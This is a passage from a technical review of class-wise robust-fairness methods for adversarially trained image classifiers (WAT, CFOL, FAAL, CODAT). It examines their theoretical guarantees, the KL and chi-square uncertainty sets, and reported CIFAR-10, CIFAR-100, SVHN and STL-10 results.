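The right-hand side isn't necessarily small either. Its first term is the weighted loss that training reached, which the theorem doesn't bound. The second term is 0.24 on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.1 and 100 epochs, which is large for losses between 0 and 1. A step size of 0.5 reduces it to 0.05, but the theorem also requires each class's average loss over training to be at least $1/(1-\eta)$ times its lowest loss, which is a factor of two at that step size.

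The theorem assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, but the TRADES loss has no upper limit. If the losses stayed below some known value, the bound would apply after rescaling, though its second term would grow with that value.

A second theorem bounds the worst class's expected robust loss on new data by its loss on the training images plus two terms. The first is based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of possible models can fit random noise, and uses the class for which this is highest. The second shrinks with the square root of the number of training images per class. As stated, the theorem holds for every model in the family, although Li and Liu say that it holds only for methods that optimise the worst class. WAT's advantage is only that it tries to make the worst class's training loss small.

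The proof also has a small gap. It uses a bound that holds for each class separately with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but assumes that the bounds for all classes hold together with the same probability. Correcting this raises the last term from about 0.06 to 0.07 for CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class and losses between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class, it rises from 0.18 to 0.27. The complexity term is probably a bigger problem, because deep networks can fit random labels and such bounds are usually too loose to be informative.

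### How well WAT works

The experimental evidence is much stronger. Two other groups have retested WAT on CIFAR-10 and got results very close to the original. The table gives the percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The first three rows use small ResNet-18-type networks.

| Test | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst | WAT, average | WAT, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | 48.64 | 21.7 | 46.04 | 30.1 |
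| *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | 49.52 | 24.5 | 46.80 | 30.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 49.05 | 20.7 | 46.16 | 30.7 |
| Li and Liu, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.22 | 20.9 | 49.12 | 30.7 |

Compared with the TRADES baseline, WAT raised worst-class accuracy by 6 to 10 points and lowered average accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The gain varies mainly because the baseline's worst-class accuracy varies, while WAT's is always between 30% and 31%. FRL raised worst-class accuracy by only about four points on small networks and usually lowered average accuracy more than WAT did. On the larger network, WAT's lead over FRL was 2.1 points, or 21 test images, which could be due to chance.

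The effect on clean accuracy is less consistent. In Li and Liu's test with the small network, WAT raised the clean accuracy of the worst class from 64.6% to 69.5%. It made no difference in Zhang and colleagues' test, and it lowered worst-class clean accuracy from 68.3% to 65.2% in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*. Average clean accuracy fell by one to two points in all three tests. WAT took about 10% longer per epoch than TRADES when Zhang and colleagues timed both, partly because it has to attack the validation images.

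WAT has produced little measurable improvement in the worst class on CIFAR-100. In all three tests, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 1% with TRADES. With WAT, Li and Liu report a gain of at least one point, Zhang and colleagues measured 3%, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* measured 1%, so the results differ by at most two test images.

Li and Liu also varied the step size on CIFAR-10. The second column shows how much more weight one class would get than another after 20 epochs if its loss were 0.4 higher.

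| Step size | Weight ratio | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack | Worst class, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1 | 48.64% | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 47.65% | 22.6% | 25.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 47.05% | 28.1% | 31.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 46.04% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 43.98% | 31.1% | 32.5% |

Most of the gain comes from raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05, which improves the worst class by 5.5 points and lowers the average by only 0.6. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the average by another two points, while the worst class improves by about a point under one attack and falls by about a point under the other. A moderate step size therefore seems best, although the theoretical bound is tightest for the largest.

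### Sampling classes instead of weighting them

*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* proposes class focused online learning (CFOL), which uses a different algorithm for the same game. WAT updates its class weights once per epoch using a validation set, whereas CFOL updates them at every training step and needs no validation set, because it draws its training images from the learned distribution over classes.

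Each step reveals the loss only for the classes drawn, so CFOL uses Exp3, a variant of Hedge for partial information. When the network gets a sampled image wrong, Exp3 divides the error by the probability of drawing that class. An error on a class with a probability of 0.05 counts as 20, which makes up for how rarely the class appears and keeps the estimate right on average. The errors are 0 or 1, so they meet the condition on the range of losses that WAT's TRADES losses break. (As printed, the update subtracts the losses, which would favour easy classes. The published sampling frequencies show that hard classes appear most often, so the sign must be a slip.)

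CFOL also mixes the learned distribution $q$ with equal weights:

$$p_c=\frac{\gamma}{C}+(1-\gamma)\,q_c.$$

With ten classes and $\gamma$ at 0.5, every class has a probability between 5% and 55%. The worst allowed mixture gives the weakest class 55%, so CFOL in effect minimises half the average loss plus half the worst-class loss. The 5% floor comes from $\gamma$, and such a floor does not always change the solution. In the Gaussian example, it keeps the hard class's weight between 25% and 75%. This range includes the required 2/3, so the optimal boundary is still −0.5.

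CFOL's theorem avoids the main weakness of WAT's. It bounds the worst class's average error over a set of checkpoints drawn at random from the whole of training, so every class is evaluated on the same checkpoints. In the example with cats and dogs, that average would be 0.5 for both. But one term of the bound is six times the highest error rate the network could have during training, whichever classes it saw. The bound is therefore uninformative unless that rate is below one in six, and the paper reports an average robust error of almost one half on CIFAR-10.

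Under 20-step PGD, CFOL raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 20.7 ± 2.5% with PGD-AT to 30.8 ± 5.2%, over three runs each. Average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 50.1%. On STL-10, worst-class accuracy rose from 5.9% to 12.3% in a single run, with no loss in average accuracy. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 0% to 4%, while average accuracy fell by three percentage points.

Choosing a different checkpoint for PGD-AT recovers about half of CFOL's worst-class gain on CIFAR-10 without any change to the training. In a single run that stopped at the best average accuracy, the worst class scored 23.5% with PGD-AT and 32.0% with CFOL. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy on held-out images raised these to 28.6% and 32.6%, which cut CFOL's lead from 8.5 points to 4. PGD-AT's average accuracy fell to 49.1%, slightly below CFOL's 49.4%.

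The paper also tests training twice, using the class accuracies from the first run to set the class probabilities in the second. This did not help the worst class, but it is a weak test of fixed weights. For classes with accuracies of 23% and 74%, the formula gives probabilities that differ by a factor of less than 1.7, and mixing with equal weights brings them even closer.

The evidence for CFOL is weaker under stronger attacks. The paper reports a worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack of 20.7% for CFOL and 12.6% for PGD-AT. In the retest by *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, CFOL reached 22.1%, compared with 18.8% for PGD-AT and 30.9% for WAT, and its average accuracy was four points below PGD-AT's. On SVHN, CFOL's worst-class accuracy under 100-step PGD was 32.8%, lower than PGD-AT's 35.8%. WAT has the better record so far, but it also starts from TRADES, which had a higher worst-class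 accuracy than PGD-AT in the same retest.

### The case against the full simplex

In the paper that introduced fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL), Zhang and colleagues write down the group DRO problem over the full simplex and reject it as too pessimistic. They cite two earlier works, neither on adversarial training.

The first is from *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016), which analyses DRO when the weight of each training example can change separately, within a limit. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, all misclassified examples are equally bad, so the worst-case weighting gives them all extra weight, by an amount that depends only on how many there are. The classifier with the fewest errors under ordinary weighting is therefore also the best in the worst case, so DRO has no advantage over minimising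 the ordinary error.

That argument fails for class weights, because it then matters which classes the errors are in. Two networks with 100 errors each are equally good when single examples are weighted, but not when classes are weighted and one network makes all its errors on cats while the other spreads them across classes. To remedy the pessimism, Hu, Niu and colleagues themselves propose weighting whole groups of examples, and they suggest class labels as one way to form the groups. In their test on a letter-recognition dataset with a linear model, weighting by class cut the error under the worst class mixture from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Weighting single examples cut the worst-case error only to 34.7%. Their paper is therefore better evidence for class-level DRO than against it.

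The second work, by Sagawa and colleagues, does concern groups. A large network can often fit its training set perfectly, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group. Group DRO then has nothing left to improve, even if the network does badly on new examples from a small group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on two image datasets. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise hair colour, and the smallest group is blond men. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

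| Dataset | Regularisation | Minimising the average | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference until a strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly. On Waterbirds it helped even with standard settings, though Sagawa and colleagues describe this as a failure too. Regularisation without group DRO made the worst group much less accurate, so the large gains require both regularisation and group DRO.

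This objection is weaker for CIFAR-10. The classes are equal in size, and fitting attacked images is much harder than fitting clean ones, so the training loss doesn't fall to zero as easily. Researchers also routinely stop adversarial training early or choose an earlier checkpoint. WAT improved the worst class by 6 to 10 points with an ordinary weight penalty, which would be hard to explain if group DRO over the simplex were bound to fail. The objection may apply better to CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many training images and WAT hardly helps.

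*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* adds that putting all the weight on one class can make training unstable and the network less accurate on new data. WAT and CFOL limit this risk by updating the class weights in small steps, and CFOL also keeps each class's probability above a minimum, so neither ever trains on the exact worst case in their shared objective.

A more basic problem is that the objective ignores every class except the weakest. A network with a loss of 1.2 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores the same as one with 1.2 on every class. Changing the loss on the other nine classes has no effect on the score unless one of them exceeds 1.2. WAT's extra option and CFOL's mixing with equal weights both reduce this problem. FAAL addresses it by restricting the class weights to a KL ball around equal weighting.

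FAAL contributes a smaller set of class weights and a different way of finding the worst weights in that set, but it was not the first method to use DRO for robust fairness. The CFOL paper, published a year earlier, states that its method fits the DRO framework and defines the uncertainty set. Li and Liu don't use the term DRO for WAT, but WAT's objective is the same as FAAL's if FAAL's ball covers the whole simplex. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call FAAL the first attempt to address robust fairness through DRO, and Shah and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, credit FAAL with the DRO approach and WAT with optimising the worst class directly.

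## Limiting how far the class distribution may shift

Group DRO over the full simplex prepares a network for any mixture of classes, including one that consists entirely of cats. FAAL allows only mixtures close to equal weighting. With $U$ for the equal weights $1/C$, Zhang and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\substack{w\in\Delta_C\\ \mathrm{KL}(U\|w)\le\tau}}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

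The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. The class weights that meet the condition form a KL ball of radius $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CIFAR-100.

### One batch in three phases

FAAL handles the three nested problems one after another for every batch of images:

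1. Attack the images. PGD finds an adversarial example for each image, as in PGD-AT.
2. Find the worst class weights. The program averages the margin loss over the attacked images of each class. A convex optimisation solver then returns the weights in the ball that make the weighted sum of these averages as large as possible.
3. Update the network. The program multiplies each attacked image's cross-entropy loss by $C$ times the weight of its class, averages the results and takes a gradient step.

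With $B$ images in the batch and $x_i'$ for the attacked version of image $i$, the network learns from

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} C\,w_{y_i}\,L(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i).$$

If $\tau$ is 0, the ball contains only the equal weights, so the factor $C\,w_{y_i}$ is 1 for every image. The loss is then the plain batch average, and FAAL becomes PGD-AT. The first and third phases can also come from TRADES, so Zhang and colleagues test two versions, FAAL-AT and FAAL-TRADES.

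FAAL computes new weights for every batch from that batch alone. Unlike FRL and WAT, it doesn't need to hold back any images, so it can train on all of them.

### Two different losses

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class. It has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified image can dominate a class's average. Suppose a batch has 13 images each of cats and dogs. For 12 of the cats, the network gives the right class a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.15. For the last cat, it gives the right class 0.0001 and puts nearly all the rest on one wrong class. For every dog, it gives the right class 0.42 and a wrong class 0.45.

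| Class | Images wrong | Average cross-entropy | Average margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 of 13 | 0.91 | −0.52 |
| Dogs | 13 of 13 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Cross-entropy would give cats more weight, although the network is wrong about every dog. The margin loss would give dogs more weight, and its range of −1 to 1 limits the influence of any single image. In Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning tests on CIFAR-10, weights from the margin loss also led to better robust fairness than weights from cross-entropy.

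The margin loss is less suitable for training the network itself. When the network is confidently wrong about an image, small changes to its outputs barely alter the probabilities, so the gradient of the margin loss is close to zero. Cross-entropy still has a strong gradient on such images.

FAAL's second phase finds the weights that are worst for the margin loss, while its third phase lowers the cross-entropy, so FAAL doesn't exactly solve the min-max problem for either loss.

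### Deriving the weights

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the ball defined by $\mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, U)$ differs from the one defined by $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, w)$. In both cases, Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ enforce the limit on the divergence and the condition that the weights sum to one. Let $\ell_c$ be the average margin loss of class $c$.

With $w$ first, the divergence is $\sum_c w_c\log(Cw_c)$. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

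$$\ell_c-\lambda\big(\log(Cw_c)+1\big)-\mu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_c\propto\exp(\ell_c/\lambda).$$

This has the same exponential form as the Hedge weights in WAT, but uses the current batch's loss instead of the sum over all past epochs.

With $U$ first, the order in Zhang and colleagues' paper, the divergence is $-\frac1C\sum_c\log(Cw_c)$. Now the condition is

$$\ell_c+\frac{\lambda}{C\,w_c}-\mu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_c\propto\frac{1}{\eta-\ell_c}.$$

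Here $\eta$ is another name for $\mu$, and it must be higher than every class's loss to keep the weights positive. In both forms, the only remaining unknown is the number that puts the weights on the edge of the ball.

Suppose three classes have margin losses of −0.4, 0 and 0.3, and the radius is 0.2. If $w$ is the first argument of the KL divergence, $\lambda$ is 0.40 and the exponentials are 0.37, 1 and 2.12. If $U$ is the first argument, $\eta$ is 0.4925 and the reciprocals are 1.12, 2.03 and 5.19. Dividing each set by its sum gives the class weights.

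| Allowed weights | Loss −0.4 | Loss 0 | Loss 0.3 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(w\|U)\le0.2$ | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(U\|w)\le0.2$ | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Full simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) uses a formula that directly gives the worst-case loss with $U$ first. This loss is the minimum, over all allowed $\eta$, of $\eta - e^{-\tau} G(\eta)$, where $G(\eta)$ is the geometric mean of the gaps $\eta - \ell_c$. In the example, this is 0.4925 − 0.819 × 0.439 = 0.133, which agrees with the table.

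Every class keeps some weight in both balls, so lowering any class's loss lowers the objective. This fixes the main problem with the full simplex, where the objective depends only on the weakest class.

The order of the arguments matters more for large radii. With $w$ first, the ball covers the whole simplex once $\tau$ reaches $\log C$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. With $U$ first, the divergence becomes infinite if any weight falls to zero, so the ball never includes a mixture that leaves out a class. At FAAL's radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one class can get at most 49% of the weight with $w$ first and 57% with $U$ first. (CFOL's limit is 55%.)

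Most earlier work on DRO puts $w$ first. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) argues for the other order because a finite sample may miss outcomes that occur in reality. A ball with $w$ first excludes every distribution that gives those outcomes any probability. This argument doesn't apply to FAAL, because the centre of its ball already gives every class some probability.

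### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues support FAAL with a theorem. It compares $L_{\text{FAAL}}$, the worst weighted loss in the ball, with $\bar L$, the equal-weight average of the class losses on test data with an unknown shift between classes:

$$\Pr\big(L_{\text{FAAL}}>\bar L\big)\;\ge\;1-e^{-\tau n+O(n)}.$$

The number of samples is $n$, and $O(n)$ stands for a term that grows at most in proportion to $n$.

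As the theorem defines them, both losses are weighted sums of the same class losses. Equal weights are at the centre of the ball, so the maximum over the ball can't be lower than the equal-weight average. In the example it is 0.13, compared with −0.03. This is true of every network and every radius, without any sampling or probability. (The one exception is that the two are equal if $\tau$ is 0 or all classes have the same loss.)

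According to the proof, the bound holds for every set of weights in the simplex. If this means that $L_{\text{FAAL}}$ exceeds the loss under any class mixture, the claim is false outside the ball. In the example, a test set drawn only from the hardest class has a loss of 0.30.

The $O(n)$ term in the exponent is a separate problem, because it could be $2\tau n$, which would make the exponent $+\tau n$ and the whole bound negative. The corresponding theorem by Bennouna and colleagues has $O(1)$ instead, which doesn't grow with $n$, so the probability of failure shrinks as the sample grows. For data with a finite number of outcomes $d$, Van Parys and colleagues give an explicit limit on that probability, $(n+1)^d e^{-\tau n}$. With ten outcomes, a radius $\tau$ of 0.5 and 128 samples, the limit is about two in ten million.

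Correcting the exponent would not make the theorem useful, because it still isn't clear what the $n$ samples are. The bounds in both sources concern independent draws from an unknown distribution. They would apply to class proportions if someone collected images at random and used the observed mix of classes to estimate the true one. Zhang and colleagues replace the observed mix with equal weights. The makers of CIFAR-10 set the dataset's class proportions themselves, so they have no sampling error to guard against.

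Chance does affect which cats are in the training set. If the test images in every class are harder than the training images, so that each loss is 0.3 higher, the equal-weight test loss in the example is 0.27, about twice the FAAL loss of 0.13 on the training data. Reweighting the classes can't protect against this, because the training and test images differ within each class.

Bennouna and colleagues address that kind of error with a ball that lets the weight of each training example change separately. They also enlarge the ball slightly by letting the examples themselves move, because a plain KL ball around a finite sample never contains a continuous distribution. The constant in their bound depends on how many small regions it takes to cover the space of possible data. For all possible 32-by-32 colour images, and movements of up to 4/255 per value, that number has more than 4,600 digits.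 Their guarantee is correct, but it gives no useful bound for any real image dataset if it has to cover every possible image.

Their experiments offer some evidence that a KL ball reduces overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-AT network had a robust error of 53.9% after 200 epochs, and their method lowered this to 49.6%. Stopping PGD-AT early lowered it further, to 46.9%. But the ball in that test was over examples, so the result doesn't show that a ball over classes would have the same effect.

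### Noise within a batch

With a batch size of 128, FAAL estimates the margin loss of each CIFAR-10 class from only about 13 images. If the losses of single images have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 13 has a standard error of about 0.14. The difference between two class averages then has a standard error of about 0.2, which is large enough to rank classes of similar difficulty in the wrong order.

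FAAL's weights don't become more equal when the differences between classes are small. Adding the same amount to every class's loss, or multiplying all the losses by the same positive number, leaves the worst weights unchanged, because $\eta$ or $\lambda$ compensates. Whenever the losses differ, however slightly, the worst weights lie on the edge of the ball. If ten classes were equally hard, chance alone would decide the weights in each batch. At a radius of 0.5 with $U$ first, the class that happened to draw the hardest images would typically get about half the weight, and the class with the easiest would get less than 3%. These differences would average out over many batches, but each update would be noisier than in ordinary adversarial training.

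Zhang and colleagues plot FAAL's weights for individual batches and find that they vary a lot, although the weak classes get more weight on average over training. They see this variation as a reason to set weights per batch. But sampling noise would produce the same pattern even if the network's accuracy on each class stayed constant, and in that case an average over several batches would be a better basis for the weights.

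They also argue that random batches need not contain equal numbers of each class, because the dataset is balanced and the batch gradient is therefore correct on average. This is true when the class weights are fixed. But FAAL computes its weights from the same images it then trains on, so a class gets extra weight in batches where its images happen to be hard. FAAL therefore partly emphasises hard images as well as hard classes.

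The problem is much worse on CIFAR-100. The chance that a given class has no image in a batch of 128 is $0.99^{128}$, or 28%, and the classes that do appear have fewer than two images on average. FAAL is then close to weighting single examples, which improves performance on the worst class mixture much less when some classes are harder than others.

When a class is absent, FAAL sets its margin loss to −1, the value for a perfect classifier. This moves weight from absent classes to present ones and uses up part of the ball's radius. In the simplest case, where 28 classes are absent and all the others have a margin loss of 0, this transfer uses the whole radius of 0.05. Every present class gets the same 17% increase in weight, so the only effect is a slightly larger training step. Solving for the weights of the present classes alone would avoid this.

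### Training from scratch

Zhang and colleagues trained a Preact-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They used ordinary adversarial training for the first 100 epochs, then turned on the class weights with a radius of 0.25, which they raised to 0.5 after epoch 150. They also averaged the network's weights from epoch 100. All figures below are percentages, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

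| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst | Robust, average | Robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.72 | 55.8 | 47.38 | 12.9 |
| TRADES | 82.54 | 66.1 | 49.05 | 20.7 |
| CFA with TRADES | 80.36 | 66.2 | 50.10 | 26.5 |
| WAT | 80.37 | 66.0 | 46.16 | 30.7 |
| FAAL-AT | 82.20 | 62.9 | 49.10 | 33.7 |
| FAAL-TRADES | 81.62 | 68.9 | 48.48 | 33.6 |
| FAAL-TRADES with AWP | 82.19 | 72.0 | 48.08 | 35.0 |

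FAAL-TRADES raised worst-class robust accuracy by 12.9 points over TRADES, while average robust accuracy fell by 0.6 points and average clean accuracy by 0.9. This is a much better trade-off than WAT's. FAAL-AT gained 20.8 points over its own baseline, but that baseline was unusually weak, with a worst-class robust accuracy of 12.9%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reported 18.8% for PGD-AT on a similar network.

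FAAL-TRADES leads WAT by 2.9 points on the worst class and 2.3 on average. Weight averaging, which FAAL uses and WAT doesn't, probably accounts for part of this lead, since it added 2.5 points to the worst class and 1.4 to the average in Wei and colleagues' tests. The worst-class lead is 29 test images, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. Running WAT with averaging, or FAAL without it, would show how much the KL ball itself contributes.

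The choice of checkpoint adds more doubt. Zhang and colleagues report the best results for each method and set no validation images aside for FAAL, so they may have used the test images to pick the checkpoints. Each of these concerns is far too small to explain the gain of 12.9 points over TRADES.

On CIFAR-100, the differences are too small to be meaningful. Worst-class robust accuracy was 3% with FAAL-AT, FAAL-TRADES and WAT, 2% with CFA and 1% with TRADES, and each percentage point is one test image in that class. FAAL-TRADES and TRADES both had an average robust accuracy of 23.57%, and WAT's was 0.7 points lower.

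Solving for new weights in every batch adds little training time. On the same graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 2.69 minutes with FAAL, compared with 2.63 for TRADES, 2.73 for FRL, 2.75 for CFA and 2.88 for WAT. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. The solver works on only one number per class, whereas the attack needs many passes through the network for every image.

### Corrupted images

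Zhang and colleagues also tested whether FAAL protects against shifts absent from training, using the CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with natural corruptions such as noise, snow and blur. The table gives worst-class accuracy in percent, averaged over the corruptions of each kind.

| Method | Noise (3 types) | Weather (2) | Blur (2) | Digital (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
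| TRADES | 56.1 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| CFA with TRADES | 55.3 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| WAT | 58.7 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| FAAL-TRADES | 61.6 | 63.2 | 56.4 | 65.2 |
| FAAL-TRADES with AWP | 64.3 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 68.1 |

FAAL-TRADES did better than WAT and CFA on all four kinds of corruption. Compared with plain TRADES, it gained 5.5 points on noise, lost 6.3 on blur and hardly changed on the other two. Over all nine corruptions, its worst-class accuracy was only half a point higher than that of TRADES, and its average accuracy was 2.2 points lower. Adding AWP raised the worst-class gain to about three points, but TRADES still had the highest average accuracy on every corruption.

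Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results on blur to adversarial training in general, and suggest that blur differs too much from adversarial noise for a small ball to cover. But TRADES, which is also adversarial training, was the best of the five methods on blur. The fairness methods all did worse, so something in them must account for the loss. The evidence for protection against unknown shifts is therefore limited to noise, the kind of corruption that most resembles an adversarial perturbation. It also doesn't directly test the KL ball, because corrupting the images doesn't change how many are in each class.

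### CODAT and the chi-square ball

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* uses the same worst-case approach with a different measure of distance. Its method, class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), limits the chi-square divergence between the class weights and equal weighting:

$$C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big(w_c-\frac1C\Big)^2\le r.$$

Let $\bar R$ be the average of the class losses $R_c$, and $V$ their variance. The weighted loss is then $\bar R+\sum_c(w_c-\frac1C)(R_c-\bar R)$. For a given distance from equal weighting, this sum is largest when each weight's shift is proportional to how far the class's loss is above or below the average. The worst weights are therefore

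$$w_c=\frac1C\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{r}{V}}\,(R_c-\bar R)\Big),$$

and the loss under these weights is $\bar R+\sqrt{rV}$. CODAT trains directly on that expression, which is the average loss plus $\sqrt r$ standard deviations. It resembles Ma and colleagues' fairly adversarial training, which penalises the variance itself.

This joint optimisation of weights and network gives the same update as first computing the weights and then updating the network, although the paper presents it as an advantage. The gradient of $\bar R+\sqrt{rV}$ is the sum of the class gradients multiplied by the worst weights $w_c$, so computing those weights first and holding them fixed for one step would move the network in the same direction. A more substantial difference from FAAL is that CODAT uses cross-entropy for both the weights and the training, which makes its objective consistent but exposes it to single images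 with extreme losses. Like FAAL, CODAT computes the class losses on each batch, so it has the same sampling noise.

Small KL and chi-square balls give almost the same worst-case loss when their radii are matched. Van Parys and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss over a small KL ball exceeds the average by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\tau$ times the standard deviation. The constant of proportionality here is $\sqrt2$, so a KL ball of radius $\tau$ acts like a chi-square ball with $r=2\tau$. In the three-class example, the chi-square ball with $r=0.4$ gives a worst-case loss of 0.15, close to the 0.13 and 0.14 from the two KL balls with $\tau=0.2$.

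CODAT's sets are narrower in practice. It uses an $r$ of 0.3 for ResNet-18 and 0.8 for WideResNet-34-10, whereas FAAL's radius on CIFAR-10 corresponds to roughly 1. With ten classes, a single class can get at most 26% of the weight when $r$ is 0.3 and 37% when it is 0.8, compared with 57% in FAAL.

The closed form is flawed because it can produce negative weights. This happens to any class whose loss is more than $1/\sqrt r$ standard deviations below the average, which is 1.8 at an $r$ of 0.3 and 1.1 at 0.8. In the three-class example, an $r$ of 0.8 gives the easiest class a weight of −0.05. On CIFAR-10, the robust error for automobiles in Xu and colleagues' PGD-AT network is 1.35 standard deviations below the average. If these errors served as losses, automobiles would have a weight of −0.02 at an $r$ of 0.8, and each update would push the network towards recognising them less accurately.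 With ten classes, only an $r$ of 1/9 or less rules out negative weights. A solver that enforces nonnegative weights, such as FAAL's, avoids the problem.

### CODAT's results

The paper also proposes a fairness elasticity coefficient (FEC) to compare methods with a baseline. It equals $e^{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is Li and Liu's score, so it ranks methods exactly as $\rho$ does but is always positive. On CIFAR-10, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy from PGD-AT's 18.8% to 32.3% while average accuracy fell from 47.01% to 46.57%, giving a $\rho$ of 0.709 and an FEC of 2.03. Like $\rho$, FEC can exaggerate small gains when the baseline's worst-class accuracy is near zero. On CIFAR-100, CODAT's FEC of 2.81 comes from classifying two images correctly in the worst class instead of one.

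The accuracies themselves are more informative. All of them are percentages under AutoAttack, and the networks are ResNet-18s except where the table gives another.

| Test | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst | WAT, average | WAT, worst | CODAT, average | CODAT, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.52 | 24.50 | 46.80 | 30.90 | 46.57 | 32.30 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19 | 27.70 | 50.10 | 30.30 | 50.16 | 33.40 |
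| SVHN | 50.52 | 29.46 | 47.02 | 33.25 | 46.27 | 38.55 |
| STL-10 | 34.68 | 9.00 | 29.66 | 11.63 | 29.54 | 13.25 |

CODAT had the highest worst-class accuracy in every row, and its average accuracy was within a point of WAT's. Its worst-class lead over WAT on SVHN, 5.3 points, is larger than sampling error would explain. The leads on CIFAR-10 with the small network and on STL-10 amount to only 14 and 13 test images. Compared with TRADES, CODAT gained between 4 and 9 points in worst-class accuracy but lost 2 to 5 points in average accuracy.

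The radius $r$ may have been tuned in CODAT's favour. The paper tried 20 values from 0.1 to 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and found that as $r$ increased, worst-class accuracy first rose and then fell, while average accuracy declined steadily. If the paper chose $r$ using accuracy on the test images, picking the best of 20 values would add a point or more by chance, as much as CODAT's lead over WAT with the small network. This affects the SVHN result less, since the sweep used only CIFAR-10.

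The CODAT paper discusses FAAL but doesn't test against it. The two can be compared indirectly through WAT, whose small-network results on CIFAR-10 are nearly the same in both papers. FAAL-TRADES beat WAT by 2.9 points on the worst class and 2.3 on average, while CODAT beat WAT by 1.4 points on the worst class but was 0.2 lower on average. Weight averaging could explain most of the difference between FAAL-TRADES and CODAT, so these results aren't a good reason to prefer a KL ball to a chi-square one.

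## Making a trained robust model fairer by fine-tuning

FAAL can also start from a network that has already finished adversarial training, mainly to save time. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* timed one epoch of TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 at 664 seconds, so 100 epochs would take more than 18 hours. An epoch of FAAL with AWP took 921 seconds, so fine-tuning for two epochs takes about half an hour.

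Zhang and colleagues add that fairness means little until a network has some robustness. Engineers can therefore get a robust network by any method they like, or download one, and deal with the weak classes afterwards. The recipe for CIFAR-10 is short:

1. Load a robust checkpoint.
2. Set the radius $\tau$ of the KL ball to 0.5.
3. Train for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.01, with new class weights for every batch.
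4. Train for a second epoch at a learning rate of 0.001, and stop.

With 128 images per batch, this comes to almost 800 updates. The two learning rates are those Zhang and colleagues use in the last two stages of a 200-epoch run, so the recipe is a much shorter version of the end of ordinary training. A rate of 0.01 is high enough to change a trained network substantially.

### Results on CIFAR-10

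Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four WideResNet-34-10 networks and two small Preact-ResNet-18s. Their default method, FAAL-AT, trains on PGD examples with cross-entropy, regardless of which loss was used to train the original checkpoint. The table gives average robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with worst-class accuracy in brackets, both in percent.

| Starting model | Before | FAAL-AT | FAAL-AT with AWP |
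|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.46 (24.40) | 50.81 (35.70) | 52.47 (36.90) |
| TRADES | 52.51 (23.20) | 50.91 (35.30) | 52.45 (35.40) |
| MART | 50.95 (22.00) | 48.63 (34.00) | 50.31 (36.40) |
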